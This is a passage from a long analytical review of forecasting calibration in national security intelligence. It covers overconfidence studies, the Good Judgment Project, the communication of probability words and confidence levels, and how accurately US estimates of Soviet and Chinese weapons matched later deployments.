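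Both overconfidence and the lean towards yes were stronger for forecasts than for statements about the present. However, only 2,546 of the judgments, about 4%, were forecasts, and Friedman could not match their difficulty to that of the factual questions. The survey is therefore much better evidence about officials' judgments of the present than about their forecasts.

Using words instead of numbers made little difference to the main result. In four rounds of the survey, Friedman had a random group of officials answer with official terms. Statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time, and statements they gave a "remote chance" were true 12% of the time. Numerical answers of 10% were much less accurate, since those statements were true 32% of the time, but the comparison is rough because the verbal answers come from fewer rounds and "remote" means less than 10%. Asking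 for numbers does not seem to have created the overconfidence, at least at the top of the scale.

### Training people to be less sure

Before taking the survey, 689 officials read a short text about the mistakes of earlier classes. It included a chart of the results and said that almost everyone had been overconfident and that nearly all participants would have scored better with less certainty. The officials spent an average of two minutes on it. Their mean Brier score (lower is better) was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for 643 officials who did not see the text, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Their answers were an average of 23 percentage points from 50%, compared with 28 for the other group, and Friedman attributes 91% of the improvement to this caution.

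That is a good result for two minutes of reading. But the trained officials did worse than someone who answers 50% to every question, and the text closed only about 40% of the gap between the untrained group and that low standard. Officials answered right after reading the text, so the experiment did not measure how long the benefit lasts.

Advising people to lower their confidence helps only if they were overconfident. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested a commercial course of three to four hours on 70 Canadian analysts. For each answer, the course asks analysts to choose between winning $1,000 if the answer is right and spinning a wheel that pays $1,000 with a probability equal to their stated confidence. Those who prefer the wheel should lower their confidence, and those who prefer to bet on the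 answer should raise it. Analysts also learn to suppose that they are wrong and think of reasons why.

Before and after the course, the analysts answered 20 true-or-false questions comparing the populations of two cities, and gave 90% ranges for the populations of 20 others. The ranges were far too narrow, containing the true figure only about 56% of the time over both sessions, though they improved a lot after training. On the true-or-false questions the analysts were underconfident. Their confidence was about 12 points below the share they got right, and training made this worse. Averaged over both tasks, their overconfidence fell from 21 points to 1, but the final figure was near zero because overconfidence on the ranges offset underconfidence on the true-or-false questions.

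Kelly and Mandel matched the questions asked before and after the course for difficulty or familiarity, but they had no untrained group for comparison. They conclude that the course mainly lowered confidence and did not make analysts better at judging how much they knew. Improvement on one task was also unrelated to improvement on the other. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* warns that if agencies only tell analysts to beware of overconfidence, they may get underconfident reports that are less useful to readers.

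### The Good Judgment Project

The best evidence that people can forecast world events with good calibration comes from the Good Judgment Project, the team led by Tetlock and Mellers that won the forecasting tournament run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA). *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 of the project's forecasts, which 2,860 volunteers made on 344 questions over three years. IARPA wrote the questions and tried to leave out events that seemed less than 10% or more than 90% likely. The volunteers were well educated, and most spent several hours a week on the task. They could update their forecasts at any time and saw their Brier scores on a leaderboard.

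Moore and colleagues checked how often the outcome that a volunteer thought most likely actually happened. The volunteers were 65.4% sure on average and right 63.3% of the time, so they were overconfident by 2.1 percentage points. (The paper's summary gives 3%.) Moore and colleagues also randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in online teams of about 15, with or without an hour of training.

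| Condition | Average confidence | Share right | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training mostly lowered the volunteers' confidence, while teamwork mostly raised their accuracy. The training covered overconfidence and excess caution. It also taught volunteers to look up how often similar events had happened, to average several opinions, and to use statistical models where they could. Its effect lasted the whole forecasting year. It is less clear why even untrained people working alone did so well. Calibration was already good at the start and did not improve with more years of experience, which suggests that feedback, an obvious candidate, may not be the reason.

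Friedman describes the same project less favourably, writing that events its forecasters gave a 95% chance happened closer to 85% of the time. This is compatible with an average overconfidence of 2 or 3 points over the whole scale, because many forecasts were only a little above 50%, where there is not much room to be overconfident. Moore and colleagues also found larger errors at the top of the scale, where forecasts of 95% were right 90% of the time and forecasts of 100%, which made up 7.8% of the total, were right only 84% of the time.

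That still leaves a difference between 85% and 90%. Friedman's source is *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014), which covers only the first two years and bases its calibration curves on yes-or-no questions. The 85% figure does not appear in the paper's text, so Friedman probably read it off the charts. Moore and colleagues had a third year of data and included questions with several possible outcomes. Either figure is far better than the result for Friedman's officials, whose 95% judgments were right 62% of the time. When 775 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, took the same survey as one War College class, they did about as well as the officials, and their 95% judgments were right 55% of the time.

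Even the tournament volunteers' early forecasts were much less reliable than their later ones. Mellers and colleagues found that forecasts of 100% were right about 70% of the time in the first fifth of a question's life and about 90% of the time in the last fifth. They blame forecasters who failed to update. Their Brier scores run from 0 to 2, so scores for yes-or-no questions must be halved to match those used here. After halving, untrained volunteers working alone in the second year scored about 0.23 in a question's first week, only slightly better than always saying 50%, and 0.13 in its last.

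Some forecasters did much better than this. Mellers and colleagues put the top 2% of forecasters from the first year into small teams, and these "superforecasters" scored about 0.125 in the first week and 0.035 in the last. They were also better calibrated, and they made 7.8 forecasts per question, while members of ordinary teams made fewer than two. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, found that forecasting skill was surprisingly consistent over time, and that cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness helped predict it. But volunteers' ratings of their own expertise on a question had little to do with how accurate or well calibrated they were. An agency that wants good forecasters would do better to check their records than their self-rated expertise.

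### Structured techniques and averaging

Agencies have put more faith in structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step methods meant to protect analysts from bias. US law has required their use since 2004. In one well-known technique, analysis of competing hypotheses, an analyst lists the possible explanations and looks for evidence against each, which resembles Friedman's advice on false positives. According to *Boosting intelligence analysts judgment accuracy*, agencies adopted most of these techniques because they sounded sensible, and there has been little effort to test them. Kelly and Mandel report that similar methods, which encourage people to consider alternatives to their best guess, have received little support in experiments.

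Mandel (2015) reports a more encouraging result in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*. Brief instruction in how to represent and combine information made analysts better at revising probabilities in light of evidence. This skill is narrower than forecasting, and analysts who combine evidence correctly can still be wrong if the evidence is poor.

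Averaging forecasts has more support. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues cite many studies in which the average of several people's predictions was more accurate than one person's. In their own experiment, volunteers who worked alone were more accurate if they could see the spread of other people's forecasts, though still less accurate than teams who could discuss their reasons. The project then combined the individual forecasts with a formula that gave more weight to some forecasters and to recent forecasts.

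The formula also moved the combined probability away from 50%, because a plain average is often underconfident. Suppose two well-calibrated analysts would each say 50% without evidence, and each has an independent clue that makes the event three times as likely as not. Each says 75%, and so does their average. Someone who knew both clues would put the odds at 9 to 1, or 90%. If both analysts had relied on the same clue, 75% would still be right, so an agency needs to know how much their evidence overlaps before choosing the size of the correction. For a secret weapons programme with one good source, the overlap may be nearly complete.

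### Why the surveys and the Canadian reports disagree

The officials in Friedman's study were extremely overconfident, while the Canadian reports that Mandel and Barnes scored were underconfident by about eight points on average. The two studies differ in almost every way, and nobody has varied one feature at a time to see which differences explain the opposite results, though the other experiments help to rule some out.

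Much of the contrast probably comes from how difficult the questions were. The Canadian analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, so they would have had to be more than 94% sure on average to be overconfident. If Friedman's officials gave 90% and 10% chances equally often, they were right about 62% of the time on those answers, so any average confidence above that would have been too high. Kelly and Mandel's analysts also fit this pattern. They were underconfident on true-or-false questions, which they mostly got right, and overconfident on the ranges, which they often got wrong.

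But people can be well calibrated on hard questions. The tournament volunteers were right only 63% of the time, yet they were hardly overconfident. In the Canadian reports, the forecasts were more underconfident on harder questions, although difficulty alone should have made them less so.

Base rates do not seem to explain much. Either 40% or 60% of the Canadian events happened. Friedman does not give the overall share of true statements in his survey, but it was probably near half too, since even the statements that officials gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time, and those they gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time.

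Who chose the questions matters more. The Canadian analysts decided what to forecast in their reports, so they could concentrate on what they knew and write "might" when they were unsure, which kept the forecast out of the scores. Friedman's officials had to put a probability on every statement. IARPA wrote the tournament's 344 questions, but the volunteers chose which ones to answer, and they answered 65 on average. Anyone who skipped a question received the median score of others in the same condition or team, so volunteers could expect a better score by skipping questions they knew less about than the others did. Choosing questions would reduce overconfidence, but none of the experiments measured by how much.

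The officials also had much less time than the Canadian analysts or the tournament volunteers. Deliberation time and frequent updating helped predict accuracy in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. However, more accurate forecasts are not always better calibrated. As the volunteers learned more about a question, their confidence rose at about the same rate as their accuracy, so a small amount of overconfidence remained. Kelly and Mandel's analysts were underconfident on simple questions about city populations, so a lack of careful research does not always make people overconfident.

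Friedman suggests that officials are intuitively overconfident and that their organisations correct this through review by colleagues, sometimes too much. That would fit the Canadian forecasts, which were more underconfident on important subjects. Review could also produce underconfidence through averaging, if colleagues with different evidence settle on a number between their own.

The tournament gives only modest support to this idea. Working in a team reduced overconfidence by about 1.5 points at most, and in no condition were people underconfident on average. The teams were strangers with no managers to please, so this is a weak test of what happens in an intelligence agency. Review also does not guarantee caution. The US reports in the prediction-market study represented the consensus of analysts from several agencies, yet when readers interpreted the reports as giving events about a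 70% chance, those events happened only 33% of the time. Kelly and Mandel also found underconfidence in judgments that no colleague had reviewed.

The Canadian study lacked clear outcomes for about 20% of the forecasts with numbers, but this cannot explain the contrast either. If the analysts were right 94% of the time and eight points underconfident, their average confidence was about 86%. Assuming they were equally confident about the unclear cases, including those cases would remove the underconfidence only if the analysts had been right on at most a little more than half of them. Even if they had been wrong on every one, their overconfidence would have been about 11 points, compared with about 28 points for the officials on judgments of 90% and 10%.

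The remaining explanation is the difference between a first guess and a finished report, which combines several of the others. Analysts writing a report know the subject, have time to look things up, can leave out weak judgments, and hear objections from colleagues. To separate these effects, an agency could have its analysts write down a probability before they start work, another when they finish the draft, and a third after review. If the probabilities moved towards 50% only at the last stage, the managers would be responsible. The agency could keep and score all three numbers.

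Forecasts of foreign technology often look much further ahead than the Canadian forecasts or the tournament questions, which stayed open for 114 days on average. Moore and colleagues note that the political experts in Tetlock's earlier research were overconfident by 12 points on average, but by more than 20 on long-term forecasts in their own fields and by about 3 on short-term forecasts outside them. An estimate of a rival's missiles five years from now goes through the same kind of review as the Canadian reports, but it is a long-term forecast by specialists in their own field, the kind on which Tetlock's experts were most overconfident.

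## How probability words and confidence levels are understood

A well-calibrated judgment can still mislead if the reader takes it to mean something else. In early 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff evaluated a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles in Cuba and overthrow Fidel Castro. Friedman and colleagues, drawing on a 1979 book by the journalist Peter Wyden, write that the Joint Chiefs privately put the chance of success at about 30% but in writing called it "a fair chance". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, later said they had expected readers to take this as "not too good". President Kennedy took it as favourable odds and authorised the landing at the Bay of Pigs, which failed. He resented that his advisers had not expressed their doubts more clearly.

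The word "fair" was only part of the problem, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff also made two different judgments in their memorandum to the secretary of defense, which contains no number. They gave a "favorable assessment" of the likelihood of initial military success and a "fair chance of ultimate success", which depended on a sizeable popular uprising or substantial follow-on forces. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X* treats the fair chance as conditional on significant local support within the first two days. If that is right, and the 30% carried the same condition, the overall chance was below 30%. A number would have helped Kennedy only if the Joint Chiefs had also told him what it referred to. The 30% seems to rest largely on what Gray remembered in 1977, 16 years after the invasion failed.

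### Turning words into numbers

Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, gave 1,202 people in the United States and Canada an invented intelligence report about 1,000 displaced civilians. In the report, an analyst judged it "likely" or "unlikely" that half of them would survive, or that half would die. Participants then estimated the probability the analyst had in mind. They had all seen NATO's scale beforehand, on which "likely" means 60–90% and "unlikely" 10–40%, though some saw a version without the percentages. One group read only the word, another the word with its range in brackets, and a third only the range.

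Among those who read only the word, the median answer was at or very near 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely". When Mandel and Irwin left out the many people who had answered 50%, the medians moved into the official ranges, so the other readers understood roughly what the analyst meant. About 11% of the word-only group gave 50% as their best, lowest and highest estimate, compared with 0.3% in each of the other groups. Mandel and Irwin suspect that these people find it hard to connect probability words with numbers. The wording of the test may also have contributed, because the only quantity in the word-only sentence was "half".

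Printing the numerical range in the sentence brought readers much closer to the official meaning, and keeping the probability word beside it made no measurable difference. Putting a scale elsewhere in the report is less effective. Only about half of the participants who had seen the full scale chose to look at it again before answering. Looking again helped those in the word-only group, but they still agreed with the scale less than people who saw the numbers in the sentence. The scale with percentages was also little better than the one without them.

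Other studies found similar results. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested four ways of presenting the US scale on 924 people and found that putting the numerical range in brackets after the word improved readers' agreement with the scale. Their measure penalised readers who gave a narrow range inside the official one, but *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* re-analysed the data with a fairer measure and found the same effect. Mandel and Irwin report that the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues had already found this with sentences from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and repeated the result with samples from 24 countries.

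An agency could also change its scale to fit its readers. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) built scales from the meanings people already give to the words. Readers understood these better than the scales then in use at the IPCC, the US National Intelligence Council and British Defence Intelligence. Such scales help the average reader but cannot remove differences in how readers interpret the words. Official scales also differ. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 66–100% to the IPCC, 60–90% to NATO and 55–80% in a US estimate. An event with an 85% chance is therefore "likely" in a NATO report and "very likely" in an American one.

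Most of these participants were members of the public, who have no practice with intelligence reports. But professionals seem to have the same problem. The experienced analysts in Stastny and Lehner's study often disagreed widely about what the same US report implied.

### What rounding costs

An analyst who thinks an event has a 62% chance and writes "likely" loses information, even if every reader knows the scale. Friedman and colleagues measured this loss using 888,328 percentage forecasts that 1,832 Good Judgment Project volunteers made on 380 yes-or-no questions. They rounded each forecast to the midpoint of its category and calculated how much worse the Brier score became. With three equal categories, for example, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%. The three categories represent confidence levels, which many analysts seem to use as if they were probabilities, and a version with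 two categories represents phrases such as "we judge".

| Forecasters | Average Brier score before rounding | Increase: seven official US categories | Increase: three categories | Increase: two categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.153 | 0.7% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.136 | 0.8% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

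Friedman and colleagues rightly conclude that using the official words consistently reduces accuracy, but for most forecasters the loss is tiny, since 0.7% of 0.153 is about 0.001. Cruder categories cause the large losses. Superforecasters lose the most because they know more, but their percentage losses also look dramatic because their scores start close to zero, where lower is better. A correct forecast of 99% scores 0.0001, and moving it to 83.3% raises the score to 0.028, which is 278 times as high but still good. With three categories, superforecasters' median loss was 55%, far below their average of 236%.

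Education, numeracy and thinking style did little to predict whose forecasts lost accuracy when rounded. Skill, training and working in a team were better predictors, so an agency would not need to hire mathematicians to benefit from finer estimates. Rounding to seven equal categories slightly improved the median score for ordinary volunteers' most extreme forecasts, presumably because it made overconfident people less extreme. People as overconfident as the officials in Friedman's survey might gain more from rounding. For example, someone who says 100% and is wrong a quarter of the time would score better on a scale that stopped at 97%.

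The test assumes the best case, in which the reader takes each word at the middle of its official range. Suppose an analyst correctly gives an event a 75% chance and calls it "likely". The expected Brier score is 0.19. If the reader takes the word to mean 50%, as the median reader in Mandel and Irwin's word-only group did, the expected score is 0.25, a third worse. Misreading can therefore reduce accuracy far more than rounding to seven words, and printing the official range beside the word would prevent much of it.

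It is unclear how far the rounding results apply to weapons forecasts. The volunteers made their forecasts an average of 76 days before a question closed. Friedman and colleagues found similar results across the time periods in their data, but acknowledge that the data cannot cover forecasts several years ahead. An analyst estimating when a rival will field a missile probably has less information to lose by rounding, so seven categories may be enough.

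### What confidence levels tell the reader

Official definitions give analysts little help in using confidence levels consistently. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (2018), examined the instructions of the US Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Intelligence Council. These list factors ranging from the quality of sources to the potential for deception, and it is hard to see how an analyst should combine them all into one rating. Counting sources can mislead, because a single conclusive source may be enough. This criticism concerns the instructions, and there is little direct evidence on whether analysts with the same sources would choose the same level.

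There is better evidence that readers misunderstand the labels. Irwin and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, found that both intelligence analysts and laypeople tended to confuse confidence with probability. Duke (2023), in *Probability and confidence*, described three overseas military operations to participants and gave them judgments with a probability word and a confidence level. Readers who understand the labels should give a wider range of probabilities when confidence is low, but participants did not do this. Printing numerical ranges helped them interpret the probability words but not the confidence levels, and varying the width of the ranges with the analyst's confidence did not solve the problem. When Duke explained the source of the analyst's uncertainty in a final experiment with 510 people, participants' approval of the operations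 matched the confidence level better.

That result fits Friedman and Zeckhauser's proposal to replace the single label with three separate statements. Analysts would say how reliable their evidence is, how widely reasonable people could disagree about the probability, and how much new information might change the judgment. The third statement, which also appears in the British guidance, is the most useful to someone deciding whether to wait.

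Suppose two analysts each give a 60% chance that a rival has begun building a missile site. The first expects a satellite pass next week to move the estimate to either 90% or 30%, with equal chances. The second expects it to move to either 65% or 55%, also with equal chances. The possible new estimates must average 60% in both cases, because an analyst who expected the estimate to rise on average should already have raised it. But a minister who would act only above 80% has good reason to wait for the pass in the first case and almost none in the second. Yet both analysts could report "low confidence" if their evidence is thin.

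Friedman and Zeckhauser illustrate the difference with two decisions. In 2007 Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, briefed President George W. Bush on a suspected Syrian nuclear reactor at al-Kibar. Hayden recalls telling him that it was "of course" part of a weapons programme. However, the agency could not find the other parts, such as a reprocessing plant, so he could offer the judgment only with low confidence. Bush replied that he could not justify a strike on that basis, because his policy required an imminent threat. The label described missing evidence, and a listener could easily have heard it as doubt. There was also little need to hurry, since analysts thought the reactor was years from producing material for a weapon and they could keep studying it. (Israel bombed it later that year.)

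The head of the CIA's Osama bin Laden team put the chance that bin Laden was in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, at 95%, while the agency's deputy director put it at 60%. President Obama asked for more intelligence in autumn 2010, but by the following spring the agencies had run out of practical ways to get it, and waiting risked losing the target. According to Friedman and Zeckhauser, the evidence was weaker and the disagreement wider than at al-Kibar, yet Obama ordered the raid because further delay was unlikely to settle whether bin Laden was there.

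Friedman and Zeckhauser tested the idea on 223 officials at the US National War College, using invented proposals for a hostage rescue, a drone strike and restrictions on air travel. Each proposal included a probability and a plain sentence on each of the three points, and all four were varied at random. In the hostage case, for example, the probability was either 60% or 75%, and the analysts either did or did not believe that more investigation could substantially change their assessment. All four influenced the officials' answers. The possibility that new information would change the assessment had twice as much effect on officials' willingness to gather more information as on any other answer, including whether to approve the proposal.

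So officials can use these distinctions when someone spells them out. The experiment does not show that they would get the same information from the word "moderate", or that analysts can predict how far their own views will move. In a second experiment, 1,000 people without special training could tell the three ideas apart when making political forecasts. This is encouraging, but telling the ideas apart is easier than predicting a change of mind.

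### The dispute over numbers

Agencies still prefer words, even though numbers are much easier to understand. Mark Lowenthal, a former intelligence official whose textbook Friedman and colleagues quote, asks what the difference is between a 6-in-10 and a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction". He thinks the analyst is relying on gut feeling in either case, and that a number would give readers a false impression of precision. The National Intelligence Council similarly wrote in 2007 that numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". James Mattis, a general and later secretary of defense, raised a stronger objection in 2008, arguing that nobody can scientifically predict the outcome of an action in war.

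The rounding results partly support Lowenthal. Forecasts of 60% and 70% are both "likely" on the US scale, and merging them reduces most forecasters' accuracy very little. This justifies using wide categories, but not hiding their limits from readers, who will supply their own numbers anyway. An analyst who fears false precision can write "55–80%", which is as imprecise as "likely" but carries less risk of misunderstanding. Mattis's objection would also rule out judgments that decision-makers have to make, because, as Friedman and colleagues point out, nobody can support a risky decision without believing that its chance of success is high enough. Vague wording can also exaggerate certainty. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes climate forecasts so imprecise that readers inferred more confidence than the scientists had intended.

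Analysts have other reasons to like words. People may find them easier and more natural, and can use them to express uncertainty about the judgment itself (Dhami, 2018). But the people who receive forecasts tend to prefer numbers, and Mandel and Irwin mention a suggestion that forecasters like words partly because forecasts in words are hard to check. In an experiment reported in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019), probability words conveyed an implicit recommendation more clearly than they conveyed a probability, and numbers did the reverse. That makes words awkward for agencies that are supposed to inform policy without recommending it. *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2024) found that people use language strategically in place of numbers when they want to persuade. Its experiments included academic researchers describing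 results to government policymakers.

Collins and Mandel found no general penalty for using a number in a forecast that fails, although some analysts may fear the embarrassment. Forecasters who called an event improbable had more credibility with a number if the event happened, and with words if it did not. For high-probability forecasts, the format made no difference.

The most serious worry about giving officials numerical probabilities is that they will treat a number as more certain than it is and take greater risks. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser set out this objection in a working paper, *How Quantifying Probability Assessments Influences Analysis and Decision Making*, and tested it on national security professionals. The published version, *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), reports that officials who received numerical probabilities were instead less willing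 to support risky actions and more willing to gather further information. This doesn't show that they made better decisions, since caution is sometimes a mistake, but it counters the main objection to giving them numbers.

In the same experiments, however, using numbers made participants more overconfident when they estimated probabilities themselves, especially those who were least accurate. Numbers are not the only cause, because officials in Friedman's later survey were also badly overconfident when they used words. But an agency that switched to percentages without training its analysts might make its estimates clearer to readers but less accurate.

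## Forecasts of Soviet and Chinese weapons checked against what was built

US estimates of Soviet forces included many numerical forecasts, such as how many missiles to expect by a certain year or when a new weapon would enter service. Few of these forecasts came with probabilities, so nobody can compute Brier scores from them. But comparing them with what was built can show whether they erred mostly in one direction and whether their ranges were wide enough.

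The CIA reviewed this record at least twice. In February 1976, Robert Hewitt and two colleagues assessed the estimates of 1966–75 in *The Track Record in Strategic Estimating*. The agency's analysts returned to the subject in April 1989 in *Intelligence Forecasts of Soviet Intercontinental Attack Forces*. Raymond Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* covers the earlier years, which include the most famous mistake.

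### The missile gap

Between 1955 and 1957 the agencies projected that the Soviet Union would have 700–800 heavy bombers. It never had more than 150, plus about 50 that served as tankers. By 1958, photographs from U-2 spy planes and a closer study of aircraft factories had ended fears of a "bomber gap". But officials were already worrying about a "missile gap", in which the Soviet Union would have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

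The first forecasts of the Soviet ICBM were good. According to Garthoff, estimates from October 1954 to March 1957 all put its initial operational capability (IOC) in 1960–61, and it came in 1961, though with fewer than the ten launchers that the definition required. In December 1957, after the first Soviet ICBM test and the launch of Sputnik, the agencies moved the expected date earlier, so real new evidence made the forecast worse. They also expected the Soviet Union to have 100 ICBMs by mid-1959 and up to 500 by mid-1961, but it had only four in 1961.

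As late as June 1961, the agencies were still far apart. CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) gives a main estimate of operational ICBM launchers and, in footnotes, the figures of those who disagreed:

| Date | Main estimate | State Department | Army and Navy | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1961 | 50–100 | 75–125 | no more than a few | at least 120 |
| Mid-1962 | 100–200 | 150–300 | 50–100 | about 300 |
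| Mid-1963 | 150–300 | 200–450 | 100–200 | about 550 |
| Mid-1964 | 200–400 | none given | 150–300 | about 850 |

Only the Army and Navy were right about the first row, which covered the present. The drafters could not confirm the location of any launch site outside the test range. They described their figure as a general approximation based on their sense of the programme's pace and on how much they had probably missed. The Army and Navy correctly thought that the pace would depend on when the Soviet Union had a less cumbersome missile. The Air Force based its view on its belief that the Soviet Union sought clear military superiority over the United States, and on the large areas that US intelligence could not see.

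The main estimate was much more accurate about mid-1964, three years ahead, than about the present, for which its figure was more than ten times too high. It forecast 200–400 launchers, and Garthoff writes that the Soviet force levelled off at 209 in 1963–65, just inside that range. Someone who checked only that forecast would have thought the estimate sound. The Air Force expected 1,450 launchers by 1966, but the Soviet Union did not reach that number until 1971.

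The ranges look too narrow. In a 1960 estimate reprinted in CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*, the agencies had admitted that their certainty "falls off markedly for the later years". Yet in June 1961 the top of the main range was exactly twice the bottom in every row, whether for the present or three years ahead. Then satellite photographs arrived, and by September the agencies had cut the range for mid-1963 to 75–125. The new range does not overlap with the June range, so at least one of them had to be wrong.

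Garthoff blames poor information and a habit of leaning towards the worst case, which analysts considered prudent. A government may well want to prepare for 400 missiles when it expects 200. But if analysts have already raised their forecast to be safe, and planners then add a safety margin of their own, the government adds two margins without knowing it.

### The build-up that followed

The agencies first expected too many Soviet ICBMs, then too few. A CIA memorandum from April 1972 lists 54 Soviet ICBM launchers at the end of 1962 and 968 at the end of 1968, with some 330 more silos under construction. By April 1972 there were 1,527, compared with 1,054 in the United States. The 1989 auditors write that the mid-1960s estimates did not anticipate this build-up. According to the Wilson Center, the 1966 and 1967 estimates also differed significantly from each other on how many ICBMs to expect.

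Hewitt and his colleagues suggest that analysts gave too much weight to the difficulties the Soviet Union would face in catching up and staying level. They suggest that analysts also underrated the political and military pressure to keep building, probably in part because the analysts doubted that going much beyond equality would have any real military value. That mistake concerned what Soviet leaders wanted, so better pictures of missile sites would not necessarily have corrected it.

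According to the June 1961 estimate, Soviet leaders had probably not yet made a firm decision on their forces for 1965–68. If so, no spy could have reported the right number in 1961, and the only accurate forecast would have been a very wide range. That would excuse the analysts for failing to predict the build-up, but not for later giving ranges too narrow to allow for it.

Albert Wohlstetter, a US nuclear strategist, disputed the popular belief that the United States always exaggerated Soviet forces and thereby drove the arms race. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), he compared all 51 long-term forecasts of Soviet strategic missiles and bombers in the US defense secretary's annual reports between 1962 and 1972 with what the Soviet Union had deployed by mid-1972. He found that the United States had systematically underestimated Soviet deployments for far longer than the three years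 or so of the missile gap.

He preferred the secretary's forecasts to the intelligence estimates because they were precise and the secretary used them to justify defence programmes. The secretary had also said that the top of his range was higher than the highest national intelligence estimate, so his forecasts should have been less likely to be too low. The underestimates are therefore stronger evidence against the claim that the United States always overestimated, and together they easily refute it.

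They are much weaker evidence that it usually underestimated. Many of the 51 forecasts covered the same build-up in overlapping years, so one misjudgment of Soviet intentions could produce dozens of errors. Wohlstetter also excluded short-term forecasts that mostly concerned launchers already under construction. This was reasonable for a study of foresight, but according to the CIA's history, near-term forecasts were more accurate in the 1960s, so including them would have improved the record. He also had a position to defend, which the Arms Control Association's *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* describes as the view that the Soviet Union was rushing ahead while the United States ambled backward.

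The most important limitation of Wohlstetter's finding of underestimation is the period it covers. His series begins in 1962, after the missile gap had collapsed, and ends in 1972, two years before a long run of overestimates began. A series from 1955 to 1961 could have seemed to prove the opposite just as easily. *Debate Over U.S. Strategy a Mixed Record* (Aspin, 1980) opens with two conflicting quotations. A retired general says that the whole intelligence community underestimated the Soviet ICBM force for a decade after the missile gap, while the scientist George Kistiakowsky says that the government's experts usually overestimated the danger. Aspin, a congressman who chaired a House subcommittee on intelligence oversight, reviewed forecasts of eight Soviet weapons developments between 1949 and the 1970s. He found overestimates, underestimates and at least two forecasts that were accurate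 or nearly so.

How accurate the estimates look can also depend on the measure, even within the same few years. While the agencies were overestimating Soviet ICBMs, they were underestimating the medium- and intermediate-range missiles aimed mainly at Europe. Wohlstetter calculates that for 1963 the two errors roughly cancelled out, so an estimate of all these missiles together would have looked about right. It also matters whether errors are measured in launchers or as a percentage of the force. For example, an error of 300 launchers would be 150% of a force of 200 but only 20% of a force of 1,500. According to the CIA's history, the underestimates of the 1960s involved about as many launchers as the earlier overestimates, but a far smaller share of the force.

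### What analysts could see and what they had to guess

Hewitt and his colleagues were fairly complimentary about the agencies' assessments of weapons that already existed. In 1966–75 the agencies usually worked out a new weapon's main characteristics and purpose soon after testing began, and well before it entered service. They got better at this as photographs became sharper and signals interception improved. They also generally tracked deployment well once it had started.

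One exception was a new submarine missile, the SS-N-8. Analysts thought its range was about 3,100 nautical miles, and at most 3,500, until it flew 4,200 in tests in November and December 1972. They had misjudged how much of its fuel capacity earlier tests had used. In three other cases, analysts could see the weapon but disagreed about some of its capabilities. The Backfire bomber, for example, suited one kind of mission but might also have been able to perform another that worried the United States more. More test data reduced these disagreements but did not always end them.

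Forecasts were worse for weapons and force levels that the Soviet Union had not yet decided on. The agencies overestimated its willingness to build missile defences beyond Moscow, even though they knew the weaknesses of the Moscow system. The Soviet Union had already deployed other expensive defences with serious faults, and analysts seem to have expected, reasonably, that it would do so again.

Forecasts of improvements in quality were mixed. Analysts correctly expected the Soviet Union to put several independently aimed warheads (MIRVs) on each ICBM by the early or mid-1970s. But they did not foresee how extensively it would rebuild its silos, or that it would greatly increase the weight its missiles could carry. No one expected much larger missiles to fit in silos of the same diameter. The Soviet Union also failed to make some advances that analysts had considered necessary or desirable,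 such as submarines quiet enough to follow American ones secretly. Analysts were better at identifying the problems Soviet engineers needed to solve than at predicting the solutions or whether they would work.

The 1976 auditors found errors in both directions in forecasts of the threat to the US Minuteman missiles. The agencies had expected highly accurate Soviet warheads too soon but had underestimated the number of warheads and the weight the missiles could carry. The auditors had judged the accuracy forecasts against later estimates, and they cautioned that their finding on accuracy held only if those estimates were correct. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) concludes that the United States seriously overestimated the capabilities of the Soviet ICBM force in the 1970s, and that the feared "window" in which US missiles would be exposed to attack never existed.

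### Right totals for the wrong reasons

Forecasts of Soviet missile numbers became accurate in the 1970s, in large part because of arms control. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced ceilings on delivery vehicles (missiles and bombers). From 1971, analysts assumed that the Soviet Union would stay within the agreed limits, and the 1989 auditors found that the resulting projections matched the number of delivery vehicles throughout the decade. Predicting whether Soviet leaders would keep to an agreement was much easier than predicting how many missiles they wanted. Aspin warned in 1980 that forecasts would probably become less accurate if the limits disappeared.

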